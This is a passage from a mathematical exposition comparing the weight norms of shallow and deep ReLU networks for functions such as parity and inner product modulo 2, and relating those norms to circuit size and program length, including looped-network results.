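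3. The sum is a ratio P/Q of degree at most about D + (E/D)·log² d, and its sign is the parity.
4. The product P·Q then has the same sign. A polynomial with parity's sign must have degree at least d, because any polynomial of lower degree has zero correlation with parity. So P or Q has degree at least d/2.

Choosing the D that minimizes the degree in step 3 shows that E is at least of order d²/log² d. Each hidden unit has at most d + 1 wires, so the network also needs at least order d/log² d hidden units.

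The same steps work for ReLU units. Since [z]₊ = (z + |z|)/2, they need only a good approximation of |z|. Newman's theorem of 1964 gives one whose degree grows as the square of the logarithm of the accuracy, and the size of the weights determines how accurate it has to be. A two-layer ReLU network whose squared weight norm is at most a fixed power of d therefore needs at least order d/log² d units to fit parity, so the zigzag is close to the narrowest network possible under this limit on the norm. A network with only √d units, if one exists, must have a norm that grows faster than any power of d.

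A second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of wires needed. The sigmoid paper shows that 3d wires are enough for every symmetric function, meaning one that depends only on the number of ones in the input. A single unit in the first layer reads all d bits and outputs a real number that encodes how many are ones. Each of d units in the second layer reads only that number and outputs nearly 1 if the count is at least k and nearly 0 otherwise, with a different k for each unit. The output unit combines these d results. The weights are at most of order d log d, and the network's outputs for the function's two values differ by at least 1/4.

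A threshold unit cannot pass on the count in this way, because it outputs a single bit. In threshold networks of any constant depth, the number of wires needed for parity must grow faster than d, even with unlimited weights. ReLU units can pass on the count exactly. One unit computes s + d, which is never negative, and the d units of the zigzag take that number as input instead of the original inputs. At d = 100 this takes 300 wires, compared with 10,100 for the zigzag with one hidden layer.

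Much less is known about sigmoid networks when there is no limit on the weights or on the gap between outputs. The paper proves that a two-layer network with m units never needs weights above 2^(O(md·log(md))), whatever function of d bits it computes. For threshold units the bound is 2^(O(d·log d)), and some functions need weights that large.

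## Short programs with exponential or infinite norm, and what a low norm guarantees

The norm of parity grows only in proportion to d, while its program hardly grows at all. Other functions with equally short programs have norms that grow exponentially with d, and some one-line formulas have an infinite norm. But in a two-layer network, a function with a low norm always has a fairly short description.

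### Inner product modulo 2

Take two strings of n bits, x and y, so that there are d = 2n inputs in all. Multiply the strings position by position and take the parity of the n products. This function is the inner product modulo 2,

(−1)^(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ),

and its program is again one line, `sum(a*b for a, b in zip(x, y)) % 2`. (The formula uses bits 0 and 1, but the network still receives them as +1 and −1.)

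A product xᵢyᵢ equals yᵢ if xᵢ is 1, and 0 otherwise. So x selects some positions, and the answer is the parity of the bits of y at those positions. Sparse parity does the same with a fixed selection, which its program has to store. For n = 2 the values are:

| x | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
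| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each row is one of the 2^n parities of y. Two different rows agree in exactly half of their places, because their product is also a parity, and a parity averages to zero. A square table of +1s and −1s with this property is a Hadamard matrix. In every large rectangle of such a matrix the +1s and −1s nearly balance, which is why the function has a large norm.

As with parity, the proof of the lower bound on the norm limits how strongly a single ReLU unit can correlate with the function.

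The free affine part had no correlation with parity, but a constant has a correlation of 2^(−n) with the inner product, since the first row contains only +1s. Even this tiny correlation matters, because the affine part can be arbitrarily large without adding to the norm. To remove it, set x₁ and x₂ to 1 and average over only the remaining 2^(2n−2) strings. Flipping either y₁ or y₂ now always reverses the answer. A constant or a single input depends on at most one of these two bits, so its products with the answer cancel in pairs when the other bit flips, and the affine part contributes nothing to the average.

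Now take a single unit. Its weighted sum plus bias splits into a part s(x) that depends on x and a part t(y) that depends on y, with the bias included in s(x). The unit's output is the length of the interval from −t(y) up to s(x), or zero if s(x) is the smaller number. In symbols,

[s(x) + t(y)]₊ = ∫ 1{s(x) > θ} · 1{−t(y) < θ} dθ,

where 1{…} is a threshold that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For each θ, the product of the two thresholds is 1 on a rectangle of the table, made of the set A of rows that pass the first threshold and the set B of columns that pass the second.

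To see how unbalanced a rectangle can be, add up the rows in A. They are perpendicular to each other and each has squared length 2^n, so their sum has squared length |A|·2^n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entries of this sum in the columns B add up to at most

√|B| × √(|A|·2^n).

With x₁ and x₂ fixed, there are 2^(n−2) rows and 2^n columns, so the total is at most 2^(3n/2−1). Dividing by the number of strings gives a correlation of at most 2·2^(−n/2) for any rectangle.

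The last step is to integrate over θ. The rectangle is empty unless θ lies in an interval as long as the unit's largest output, which is at most 2√d. The weighted sum supplies at most √d of this and the bias another √d, since Ardeshir and colleagues point out that a unit with a larger bias is affine on the whole ball and therefore free. A unit's correlation is thus at most 4√d·2^(−n/2), and

R-norm of the inner product ≥ 2^(n/2)/(4√d) = 2^(d/4)/(4√d).

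At d = 100 the bound is about 839,000, while the norm of full parity is at most 503. At d = 1,000 the bound is about 10⁷³. The parity of 500 random inputs out of 1,000 needs a program nearly a thousand bits longer than the inner product, yet its norm is at most 2,508. Allowing a network to be off by up to 1/2 at every string only halves the bound, because the network still has a correlation of at least 1/2.

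Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues published closely related results much earlier, in the 2013 paper *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Restricted Boltzmann machines are generative models with one layer of hidden units. The logarithm of the probability that such a model assigns to a string is, up to a constant, the output of a two-layer network whose units are smoothed ReLUs. They found that n² + 1 units are enough for parity on n bits, or for any other function of the number of ones. But one function that takes only one more operation to compute than parity needs exponentially many units, unless the weights grow faster than exponentially.

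They convert ReLU networks exactly into threshold networks with n times as many units, which lets them use earlier lower bounds by Hajnal and colleagues (1993) and Forster (2002). *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* notes that lower bounds for two-layer threshold networks with small weights also apply to sigmoid networks with limited weights and a clear gap between outputs.

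These older bounds are on the number of hidden units, and they put a limit on the weights. The R-norm bound above holds for any number of units, including infinitely many. It depends on the network having only one hidden layer, because a network with more layers can first compute the n products and then their parity.

### Functions with infinite norm

The norm of any function on d-bit strings is finite, because a network can have a separate unit for each of the 2^d strings. The norm of a function on all real inputs may be infinite.

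The maximum of two numbers has a low R-norm. It equals x₁ + [x₂ − x₁]₊, where the first term adds nothing to the norm and the second is one unit with an R-norm of √2. But the maximum of three numbers has an infinite R-norm.

This is because a ReLU unit bends along an entire hyperplane, whereas the maximum of three numbers bends along only part of the hyperplane x₁ = x₂. Where x₃ is larger than both x₁ and x₂, the maximum is x₃ and has no bend. A network with finitely many units cannot make a bend that stops partway, because anything that cancels the bend on one part of the hyperplane cancels it everywhere. Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, likewise found a function of real inputs that no sum of ReLU units can represent, however many units it has.

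An infinitely wide network might still manage it, with a continuum of very faint bends that add up to a sharp one in some places and to nothing in others. Ongie and colleagues conjectured that this is impossible at finite norm. McCarty (2023), in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture in two steps:

- If the units along a single hyperplane have a nonzero total weight, the function bends in every ball that the hyperplane passes through, however small the ball.
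- If no single hyperplane has any weight of its own, and the function is piecewise linear, then all the weights are zero apart from an affine part.

For the maximum of three numbers, every hyperplane passes through some region where the function is affine. The first step therefore shows that no single hyperplane can have nonzero weight. By the second step, the function would then be affine everywhere, which it isn't. So no choice of weights with a finite total can represent the maximum.

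The same argument covers every piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region, in two or more dimensions, except the zero function. Ongie and colleagues had already proved this for nearly all such functions, leaving out only some with specially aligned bends. Their example is a pyramid,

f(x) = [1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|]₊,

which a network with two hidden layers computes exactly with finitely many units. The maximum needs no more depth than that. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) constructs the maximum of any n numbers with two hidden layers, using weights that take only polynomially many bits to write down.

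A function without sharp bends can also have an infinite norm. One example is the smooth bump that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)² inside the unit ball and zero outside. Ongie and colleagues calculate that its R-norm is about 46.3 in three dimensions but infinite in five. The program for this bump is the same in every dimension, apart from the number of inputs, d. For odd d ≥ 3, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)^k has a finite norm only if k is at least (d + 1)/2, so it has to flatten out more smoothly at its edge as d grows.

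These infinite values concern only exact representation on the whole of space. On any bounded region, a two-layer network of finite norm can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. An infinite R-norm means that the norms of networks that approach the function everywhere must grow without limit, but it doesn't determine how quickly. It has no bearing on parity and the inner product, where the network has to match only finitely many strings.

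*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for some families of functions of two points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, a network with one hidden layer needs a norm exponential in d log d to get within a fixed error. With two hidden layers, a norm polynomial in d is enough. So a network with one hidden layer can need an exponential norm on a bounded domain even when some error is allowed and the inputs are not bits.

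### From a low norm to a short description

A low norm does limit how complicated a function can be. Suppose that f has R-norm B, and scale its input weight vectors to length 1 as before, so that its output weights add up to B in absolute value. However many units there are, a random sample of them is enough:

1. Draw m units at random, choosing unit j with probability |aⱼ|/B.
2. Give each drawn unit the output weight B/m or −B/m, whichever has the sign of aⱼ.
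3. Add the original affine part.

On average over the draws, this network has exactly the right output at every input. How far a single draw strays depends on the size of the units' outputs. Over all strings of +1s and −1s, the mean square of w·x is 1, so the mean square of a unit's output is at most 1 + b², which is at most d + 1. The mean squared error of the sampled network is therefore at most B²(d + 1)/m on average, and at least one draw does no worse than the average. To reach a root-mean-square error of e, it is enough to take

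m = B²(d + 1)/e² units.

Parkinson and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of points on unit spheres, following Barron's 1993 argument. In their version, more than 3R²/e² units are enough, where R is half the network's squared norm, including biases. This bound has no factor of d because the length of their inputs does not grow with the dimension. The sampled network's squared norm is at most twice the original's.

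A low norm would allow a narrow network, so a function that needs very many units must have a high norm. The exponential norms follow from this argument, which also turns older bounds on the number of units, such as those of Martens and colleagues, into bounds on the norm.

Sampling also gives an approximate description of the function. Each unit has d input weights and a bias, so m units have about B²d²/e² numbers in total. Rounding each number to a multiple of e/(B(d + 1)) changes the output by at most e/2, so each number takes log₂(dB/e) bits, up to a constant factor. The affine part adds d + 1 numbers. A function of norm B can therefore be described approximately in B²d²/e² bits, up to logarithmic factors.

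If the function takes only the values +1 and −1, the description can be exact. As with the averaged sawtooths for parity, using about d times as many units keeps the error below 1 on all 2^d strings, so the sign of the output is always correct. A program that contains the rounded weights, evaluates the network and returns the sign therefore computes the function, and its length is about B²d³ bits, up to logarithmic factors.

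Sampling gives only a fairly short description. For full parity at d = 100, with a norm of 503 and an error of 1/2, the sampled network has about 10⁸ units and takes about 10¹⁰ numbers to describe. That is far shorter than the table of all of parity's values, which has about 10³⁰ entries, but far longer than a one-line program.

### Random functions

By the sampling argument, a function of norm B has a description of about B²d³ bits times a logarithm that is of order d for the values of B that matter here. Most functions have no description much shorter than their table, which has 2^d entries. For these functions, B²d⁴ must therefore be at least of order 2^d, so B must be at least of order 2^(d/2)/d².

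Counting thresholds gives a slightly better bound with an explicit constant. A hyperplane can split the 2^d strings in at most 2^(d²) ways, and a ReLU unit is an integral of such splits over a range no longer than 2√d. Any one split typically has a correlation no larger than 2^(−d/2) with a random function, and the largest correlation over all 2^(d²) splits is almost certainly below about 1.2·d·2^(−d/2). After a small correction for the affine part, the R-norm of nearly every function is at least 2^(d/2)/(2.5·d^(3/2)) for d ≥ 100.

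Every function on strings of d +1s and −1s is a weighted sum of the 2^d parities of subsets of the inputs. If the function's values are ±1, the squares of these weights add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at most 2^(d/2). Since each parity has an R-norm of at most about 5.01d, the function's R-norm is at most about 5.01d·2^(d/2). The norm of a random function is therefore within a polynomial factor of the largest possible.

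| Function of d bits | Shortest program, given d | R-norm | R-norm at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | constant | d/8 to 5.01d | 12.5 to 503 |
| Inner product modulo 2 | constant | 2^(d/4)/(4√d) to 5.01d·2^(d/2) | 8 × 10⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Random function | about 2^d bits | 2^(d/2)/(2.5·d^(3/2)) to 5.01d·2^(d/2) | 5 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The inner product has an exponential norm despite its very short program, as does a random function, which typically needs a very long one. The bounds put the exponent for the inner product between d/4 and d/2, so they don't determine whether its norm is as large as a random function's.

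A function with an exponential norm isn't necessarily hard to write down. Parkinson and colleagues remark that even exponentially large weights take only polynomially many bits. This is one reason why a low norm implies a short description but not the reverse. The sampling argument turns a small total weight into a short list of units, but a function with a short program can still require a large total weight.

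Some functions with a short program have a norm close to the maximum. Given d, a program can go through all the tables of 2^d values in a standard order, compute the minimum norm of each to sufficient accuracy, and stop at the first one whose norm exceeds 2^(d/2)/(3·d^(3/2)). For d ≥ 100 the search always succeeds, because nearly every table qualifies. The program's length is the same for every d, and its running time, though impractically long, does not count toward that length.

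## The case that two-layer networks are to blame: parity with more depth

A program for parity goes through the bits one at a time and updates a running result. A network with one hidden layer has no intermediate results to build on. Perhaps the high norm of parity comes from the network's lack of depth, and adding layers would remove it.

Adding layers removes most of parity's weight norm. A network with 20 hidden layers and 40 units computes the parity of about a million bits with a squared weight norm of about 152. With one hidden layer, the squared norm is at least 262,000, however wide the network is.

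### Folding the count

The construction uses the tent map, which Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds from two ReLU units:

T(z) = 2[z]₊ − 4[z − 1/2]₊.

As z goes from 0 to 1, T(z) rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0.

Suppose the number of bits is a power of two, d = 2^m, and let z be the average of the bits. If k of them are ones, z = k/2^m. The tent map turns this into k/2^(m−1) if k is at most half of 2^m, and into (2^m − k)/2^(m−1) otherwise. Since 2^m is even, 2^m − k is odd exactly when k is. So the denominator halves and the numerator stays odd or even as it was. After m applications the denominator is 1 and the numerator is 0 or 1, which is the parity. For eight bits:

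| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average z | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
| After one tent map | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| After two | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After three | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each application takes one hidden layer of two units, and the output 1 − 2z converts the final bit to +1 or −1. If d is not a power of two, we divide the count by the next power of two instead, and the same argument applies.

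Telgarsky used the tent map on a simpler problem, 2^k evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels. The sum of two piecewise linear functions has at most about as many pieces as the two have together, while composing them can multiply the number of pieces. A deep network can therefore fit all the points with a number of units proportional to k. A network with l layers gets at least a sixth of the points wrong if it has at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units in each layer.

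### The weight norm of the folds

Telgarsky counts units and does not give a weight norm, but the squares are easy to add up:

- The first hidden layer has 2d input weights of size 1/(2d). Their squares add up to 1/(2d), which is practically zero.
- In each later hidden layer, both units read the previous two with weights 2 and −4. That makes 2 × (4 + 16) = 40 for each of m − 1 layers.
- The output has weights −4 and 8, whose squares add up to 80.

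The squared weight norm is thus about 40(m − 1) + 80, or 840 for d = 2²⁰. With one hidden layer, the R-norm of full parity is at least d/8, and the squared weight norm is twice the R-norm, so it is at least d/4 = 262,144. This comparison slightly favours the shallow network, because the R-norm allows an affine part without counting its weights, while the deep network's norm counts every weight except the biases.

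A more symmetric form of the same network is cheaper. Let y = 1 − 2z, which starts out as the average of the +1 and −1 inputs. In terms of y, the tent map is

y → 2|y| − 1 = 2[y]₊ + 2[−y]₊ − 1.

With two inputs, one application gives |x₁ + x₂| − 1, the earlier formula for two-bit parity. All the weights between layers now have size 2, and the squares add up to about 16(m − 1) + 8, or 312 for d = 2²⁰.

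Rescaling reduces this further. It works between whole layers as it did within single units, and it leaves unchanged the product of the layers' sums of squares, which is 8^m here. There are m + 1 layers of weights, and their total is smallest when all of them have the same sum of squares:

squared weight norm = (m + 1) × 8^(m/(m+1)).

For m = 1 this is 4√2, the cost of two-bit parity with one hidden layer. For m = 20 it is about 152.

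The saving depends on having enough layers. A zigzag with q pieces, applied p times in a row, gives a zigzag with q^p pieces, so a network with fewer layers can compute parity by folding more often in each. The same calculation for d = 2²⁰ gives:

| Hidden layers | Pieces per layer | Hidden units in total | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 4.3 billion |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 7.9 million |
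| 4 | 32 | 128 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 152 |

These are the norms of particular networks, and other networks may have smaller ones. Averaging over many directions, for example, reduces the norm in the first row to about 5 million. But with four hidden layers, the norm is below the proven minimum for one hidden layer. For a fixed number p of hidden layers, the norm of this construction is of order d^(3/(p+1)), which is still a power of d. It falls to order log d only if the depth also grows like log d.

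The deep network's norm stays low even when biases are counted. Before the last rescaling, including them raises its squared norm only from 312 to 351. For one hidden layer, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* gives an upper bound of 6k^(3/2) on the norm of the whole parameter vector, including biases, when k inputs are relevant, which is 36k³ when squared.

Parkinson and colleagues warn against comparing norms directly across depths, because the result depends on conventions such as how we combine the layers. They divide the sum of squares by the number of layers. By this measure, which includes biases, the folding network has a norm below 18 for every d, so the norm of full parity stays bounded if the depth grows like log d. The convention doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same depth, because it divides all their norms by the same number.

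### Inner product modulo 2 with two hidden layers

With one hidden layer, parity's norm grows only linearly in d, so more depth can at most replace a power of d with a logarithm. A second hidden layer reduces the norm far more for the inner product modulo 2, whose norm is exponential with one hidden layer.

The first hidden layer computes the n products of bits, and the second computes their parity. With inputs of +1 and −1, the unit

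[−(xᵢ + yᵢ)/2]₊

equals 1 if both inputs are −1, meaning that both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer has one such unit for each position. Their sum c is the number of products equal to 1, and the n units of the second hidden layer compute the zigzag

1 − 2[c]₊ + 4[c − 1]₊ − 4[c − 2]₊ + …,

which ends at the corner c = n − 1. After the best rescaling, the squared weight norm is of order n^(4/3). For n = 50, or 100 inputs, it is about 1,100, while one hidden layer needs at least 1.7 million. For 1,000 inputs it is about 24,000, and the minimum for one hidden layer is around 10⁷³.

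Replacing the zigzag with repeated folding lowers the norm to order log n. For 2²⁰ inputs it is about 267, compared with 152 for full parity. The two functions have programs of nearly the same length, and the known upper bounds on their norms in deep networks are also close.

### Depth separation in general

The gap in norm that Parkinson and colleagues prove for functions of two points on the unit sphere also applies to learning. To show this, they use a sawtooth of the inner product of the two points, u and v,

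f(u, v) = ψ(√d · ⟨u, v⟩),

where ψ goes through 3d full cycles between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Two random points have an inner product of about 1/√d in size, so the factor √d spreads typical values across the sawtooth.

With two hidden layers, the first approximates the inner product. For unit vectors,

⟨u, v⟩ = ½·[(u₁ + v₁)² + … + (u_d + v_d)²] − 1,

so the layer only has to approximate squares, which it can do as closely as desired with many units of small total weight. The second layer computes the sawtooth with 6d + 2 units. The norm is of order d^(5/2) and does not increase as the approximation improves.

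The lower bound for one hidden layer adapts a method that Daniely published in 2017. It compares the sawtooth with polynomials of degree below 2d:

1. Such a polynomial has at most 2d − 1 roots, so it keeps the same sign throughout at least d + 1 of the 3d cycles.
2. The sawtooth is positive for half of each cycle and negative for the other half. In each of those d + 1 cycles, the polynomial therefore has the wrong sign half of the time.
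3. So no polynomial of degree below 2d comes close to the sawtooth.
4. Daniely's theorem turns this distance into a lower bound on the norm, multiplied by the square root of the dimension of a space of functions on the sphere. That dimension exceeds 2^d once d is large.

A network with one hidden layer therefore needs a norm exponential in d to get within a small fixed error.

A network with one hidden layer can fit a set of training examples with a separate bump for each, at a norm slightly more than proportional to their number. If there are fewer than exponentially many examples, this norm is much lower than the norm needed to approximate the true function. Any method that trades off training error against norm in the best possible way will then return a function whose norm is too low for it to be close to the true function. Parkinson and colleagues show that this holds even if the method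 can use the true function to choose the tradeoff. With two hidden layers, order d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough to bring the mean squared error down to ε, and they expect that the true requirement is smaller.

In the other direction, a second hidden layer never hurts much. Since x = [x]₊ − [−x]₊, an extra layer can pass the inputs through unchanged. For n inputs, it adds 2n to the sum of squared weights and at most doubles the rest. Parkinson and colleagues use this to prove that if one hidden layer can learn a function from polynomially many examples, so can two, although their bound on the number of examples is raised to about the sixth power. The functions easy to learn with one hidden layer are thus a strict subset of those easy to learn with two. These results are for inputs spread uniformly over the two spheres and assume that training finds the best tradeoff between error and norm.

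### Deep norms far below program length

So far, depth has brought the norm closer to program length. But it also makes the norm very low for functions that have no short program.

The folding network can compute the parity of any subset of the inputs by giving every input outside the subset a weight of zero, which does not raise the norm. At d = 2²⁰, there are 2^1,048,576 subsets, and the network can compute the parity of each with a squared weight norm of at most 152. Most of these parities need a program of about a million bits.

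The network stores these million bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in its first layer. Before rescaling, each nonzero weight is about one millionth, and their squares sum to at most 2/d. The pattern therefore adds very little to the weight norm, as long as weights can be arbitrarily small. If weights had to be multiples of a fixed step, storing the pattern would add more.

The following compares four functions at d = 2²⁰. As before, the program lengths count only the bits that specify the relevant inputs.

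| Function of 2²⁰ bits | Bits to specify the inputs | Squared norm with one hidden layer, at least | Squared norm with many layers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten random inputs | 178 | 2.5 | 24 |
| Parity of a random half | 1,048,566 | 131,072 | 144 |
| Full parity | 0 | 262,144 | 152 |
| Inner product modulo 2 | 0 | more than 10^78,000 | 267 |

A function's norm can also be smaller than its program length with one hidden layer. The majority function on a random half of the inputs has an R-norm of at most √(2d), or about 1,450 here, but needs about as long a program as the parity of that half. Adding depth widens such gaps between norm and program length, and creates them for parity as well.

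Adding depth also never gives full parity a lower minimum norm than the parity of ten inputs or of a random half, even though most of those parities need longer programs. At any depth, fixing some inputs of a full-parity network at +1 gives a network that computes the parity of the others with no greater norm. In a deep network, the difference in minimum norm is at most logarithmic.

### A norm that depth does not lower

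The deep network has a small weight norm partly because weight decay adds up the squared weights across layers. Each fold doubles the slope, so m folds multiply it by 2^m, while the sum of squares grows only in proportion to m. Telgarsky points out that an analysis based on the function's steepness can therefore miss the benefit of depth.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) studies a norm that does not allow this saving. For ReLU networks it equals the path norm, which is found by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products over all paths. In the folding network, every fold multiplies this sum by 2 + 2 = 4, so after m folds it is 4^m = d². A single hidden layer that computes the same zigzag from the average y has a path norm of about 2d², so using twenty layers reduces the path norm by a factor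 of only about two.

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that, for functions of a single input, adding layers to a network with one hidden layer lowers the norm by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the depth. With several inputs, they show that a deep network of low norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any one direction. They conclude that many known advantages of depth come from rescaling that builds up from layer to layer, rather than from the repeated use of ReLUs.

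The theorem on single inputs covers the zigzag but not every network that fits parity, since a network can fit parity on all the strings with a function that varies in many directions. The theorem also concerns a different penalty from weight decay. The two-layer network therefore explains the high norm of parity when the norm is the sum of squares, but this explanation does not hold for every reasonable norm.

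### Circuit size

If depth makes the norm grow with the work needed to compute a function, a natural measure of that work is circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that computes it. One direction is straightforward, because a small circuit gives a deep network with few weights, none of them large. If +1 means true and −1 means false, OR is the maximum of two numbers, AND is the minimum and NOT is a change of sign. A few ReLU units with weights of limited size can compute each of these.

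The other direction, from small weights to a small circuit, is harder. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a version of it for ResNets, networks in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing it. He does not use the sum of squares. In the simplest form of his measure, each weight counts in proportion to its effect on the output:

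R_lin = sum over all weights of |weight| × (typical change in the output per unit change in that weight).

This choice comes from a pruning argument. We can delete most of the weights at random, keeping a weight with higher probability if it has a larger effect, and scale up the rest to compensate. To first order, about R_lin²/ε² remaining weights are enough for an error of ε, however large the original network was. This resembles the sampling argument for one hidden layer, where the number of units also grew with the square of the norm.

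The first-order estimate ignores interactions between deleted weights, so Jacot uses a stricter measure, R, for a rigorous proof. R multiplies each weight by its largest possible input and by a bound on how sensitive the output is to the result. It then raises each layer's total to the power 2/3, adds these up, and raises the sum to the power 3/2.

#### When circuits become nearly convex

No circuit computes a general real-valued function exactly, so Jacot counts the gates needed for an error of ε. If this count grows no faster than ε^(−γ), he calls γ the rate. His first theorem concerns rates above 2, which he calls the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime.

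The error of a Monte Carlo estimate falls with the square root of the number of samples, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples. We can approximate an average of many functions, each with a rate γ above 2, by sampling some of them. If we use rough versions of many samples and accurate corrections for only a few, the average has the same rate γ. The constant in front depends on γ but not on how many functions we average.

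In this regime, the functions that circuits of limited size can approximate form a nearly convex set, meaning that an average of functions from the set lies in the set enlarged by a constant factor. Finding the smallest circuit that fits given data is usually a discrete problem, and no known algorithm does much better than trying all circuits. Minimising a convex quantity is much easier. Jacot hopes to prove that training finds approximate solutions in this way, but he has not yet done so.

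His main theorem bounds circuit size from both sides, for functions that vary smoothly enough. Let ω > 1, and ignore logarithmic factors:

- If circuits of size about ε^(−ω) approximate a function to within ε, so do ResNets with R of about ε^(1−ω).
- If ResNets with R of about ε^(1−ω) approximate a function to within ε, so do circuits of size about ε^(−2ω).

Converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can therefore square the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees a circuit with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates. The conversion from circuit to ResNet also uses a measure of size that favours circuits with few layers and many gates in each.

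#### Circuit size and parity

The main theorem cannot determine how the weight norm of parity grows with the number of bits, d, because its constants are polynomial in d and could hide the difference between log d and d.

Two steps of the proof have no such factors, and they give upper and lower bounds on R for full parity. A circuit for full parity needs at least d − 1 gates, since it has to combine d inputs two at a time. Order d gates are enough if they form a tree that takes the parity of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. Jacot's conversion of gates into ReLU units turns this tree into a ResNet with R of order d. By his pruning bound, a ResNet for parity also gives a circuit of size slightly more than R². That circuit needs at least d − 1 gates, so R must grow at least almost as fast as √d.

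For parity, we can close this gap by using the definition of R directly. Flipping any input changes the output by 2, so the contribution of each input's first-layer weights, multiplied by the sensitivity of the output, must be at least 1. With d inputs, R is therefore at least d. The folding network, written as a ResNet, has an R of at most about 17d. Its first-layer weights have size 1/d, but the later folds multiply any change by d, so the two factors cancel. For the parity of k inputs, the same argument gives order k.

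Jacot's R and the squared weight norm give very different values for the same network. For d = 2²⁰, the squared norm is 152, while R is at least a million. R grows with circuit size because it includes a penalty for small weights that have large effects. Weight decay has no such penalty, and the squared norm for parity is far below the d − 1 gates that any circuit needs. A theorem about R therefore does not show that weight decay minimises circuit size.

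Even if the norm matched circuit size exactly, it would not match program length. Jacot notes that circuit size and program length differ when a program runs for much longer than its own length. He shows that there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates. This is too few to compute all functions of d bits when T is about 2^d/(3d). A short program can find a function that no circuit of that size computes, by the same kind of search that found functions with a norm close to the maximum. In this extreme case, the program has constant length given d, but any circuit for the function is exponentially large.

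Parity shows a milder version of this difference. Its program runs the same line of code only about d times, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for each repetition.

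## The case that norm equals program length: looped networks with fixed precision

A looped network applies the same weights at every step, just as a program runs the same line of code for every bit. It can therefore compute parity by reading one bit at a time and keeping a running result. Let s be the running bit, which starts at 0, and let x be the next bit of the string. The update is

s → |s − x| = [s − x]₊ + [x − s]₊.

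If x is 0, s stays the same, and if x is 1, s flips. For the string 1011:

| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit read, x | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running bit, s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final 1 means the number of ones is odd. The update uses two ReLU units with six weights, all of size 1, so the squared weight norm is 6. A longer string needs more steps but no more weights. An unlooped network with a separate copy of the update for each of the d bits would have a squared norm of about 6d.

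Parity needs only two states, even and odd, but most programs need more memory. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) points out that n on-off units have only 2^n possible states, so if a fixed map is applied to them repeatedly, the sequence of states must eventually repeat. A looped network that can run every program therefore needs memory that grows as the network runs.

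### Musat's theorem

Musat studies looped transformers, which have such a memory. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each position in a string. Its attention layer copies information between positions, and a small ReLU network then updates each position separately. Musat's model applies one such block repeatedly and adds an empty position after every step. The loop stops when a designated output becomes positive. Every position and every step uses the same weights, so they count only once toward the norm.

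Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and is below a fixed maximum M. Only the weights have this fixed precision; the intermediate results are exact fractions of any length.

Let K be the program length of a function from strings to strings that some program computes on every input. Musat proves that, as K grows,

least squared norm / δ² ~ K / log₂ K,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The preprint's title equates norm with program length, but the theorem divides the program length by its logarithm. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, the right-hand side is about 52,400.

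Dividing K by log₂ K preserves the order of functions for all but the shortest programs, because the quotient increases with K. The order by norm can still differ, because the theorem gives the norm only approximately. A function whose program is ten per cent longer than another's has the greater norm once both programs are long enough, but if the programs differ by only a few hundred bits, the theorem does not determine which norm is greater, however long the programs are.

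### From weights to a program

To prove that the norm cannot be much smaller than K/log₂ K, Musat turns a network into a program. A non-zero weight has a size of at least δ, so the number W of non-zero weights is at most the squared norm divided by δ². The program describes the network as follows:

1. Delete all units that have no non-zero weights. This leaves order W units, and matrices with at most W rows and W columns.
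2. For each row of each matrix, record how many non-zero weights it contains. For all the rows together, this takes order W bits.
3. For each non-zero weight, record its column, which takes log₂ W bits, and its value, which takes a constant number of bits because there are only finitely many values.
4. Add a fixed program that reads this description and runs the network.

The total is W log₂ W bits plus a constant multiple of W. No program for the function is shorter than K, so W must be at least about K/log₂ K.

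This argument also applies to fixed-precision networks without a loop. Such a network has a description of this length too, so its norm cannot be far below its program length. The loop is needed only for the converse, that a short program gives a small norm.

### From a program to weights

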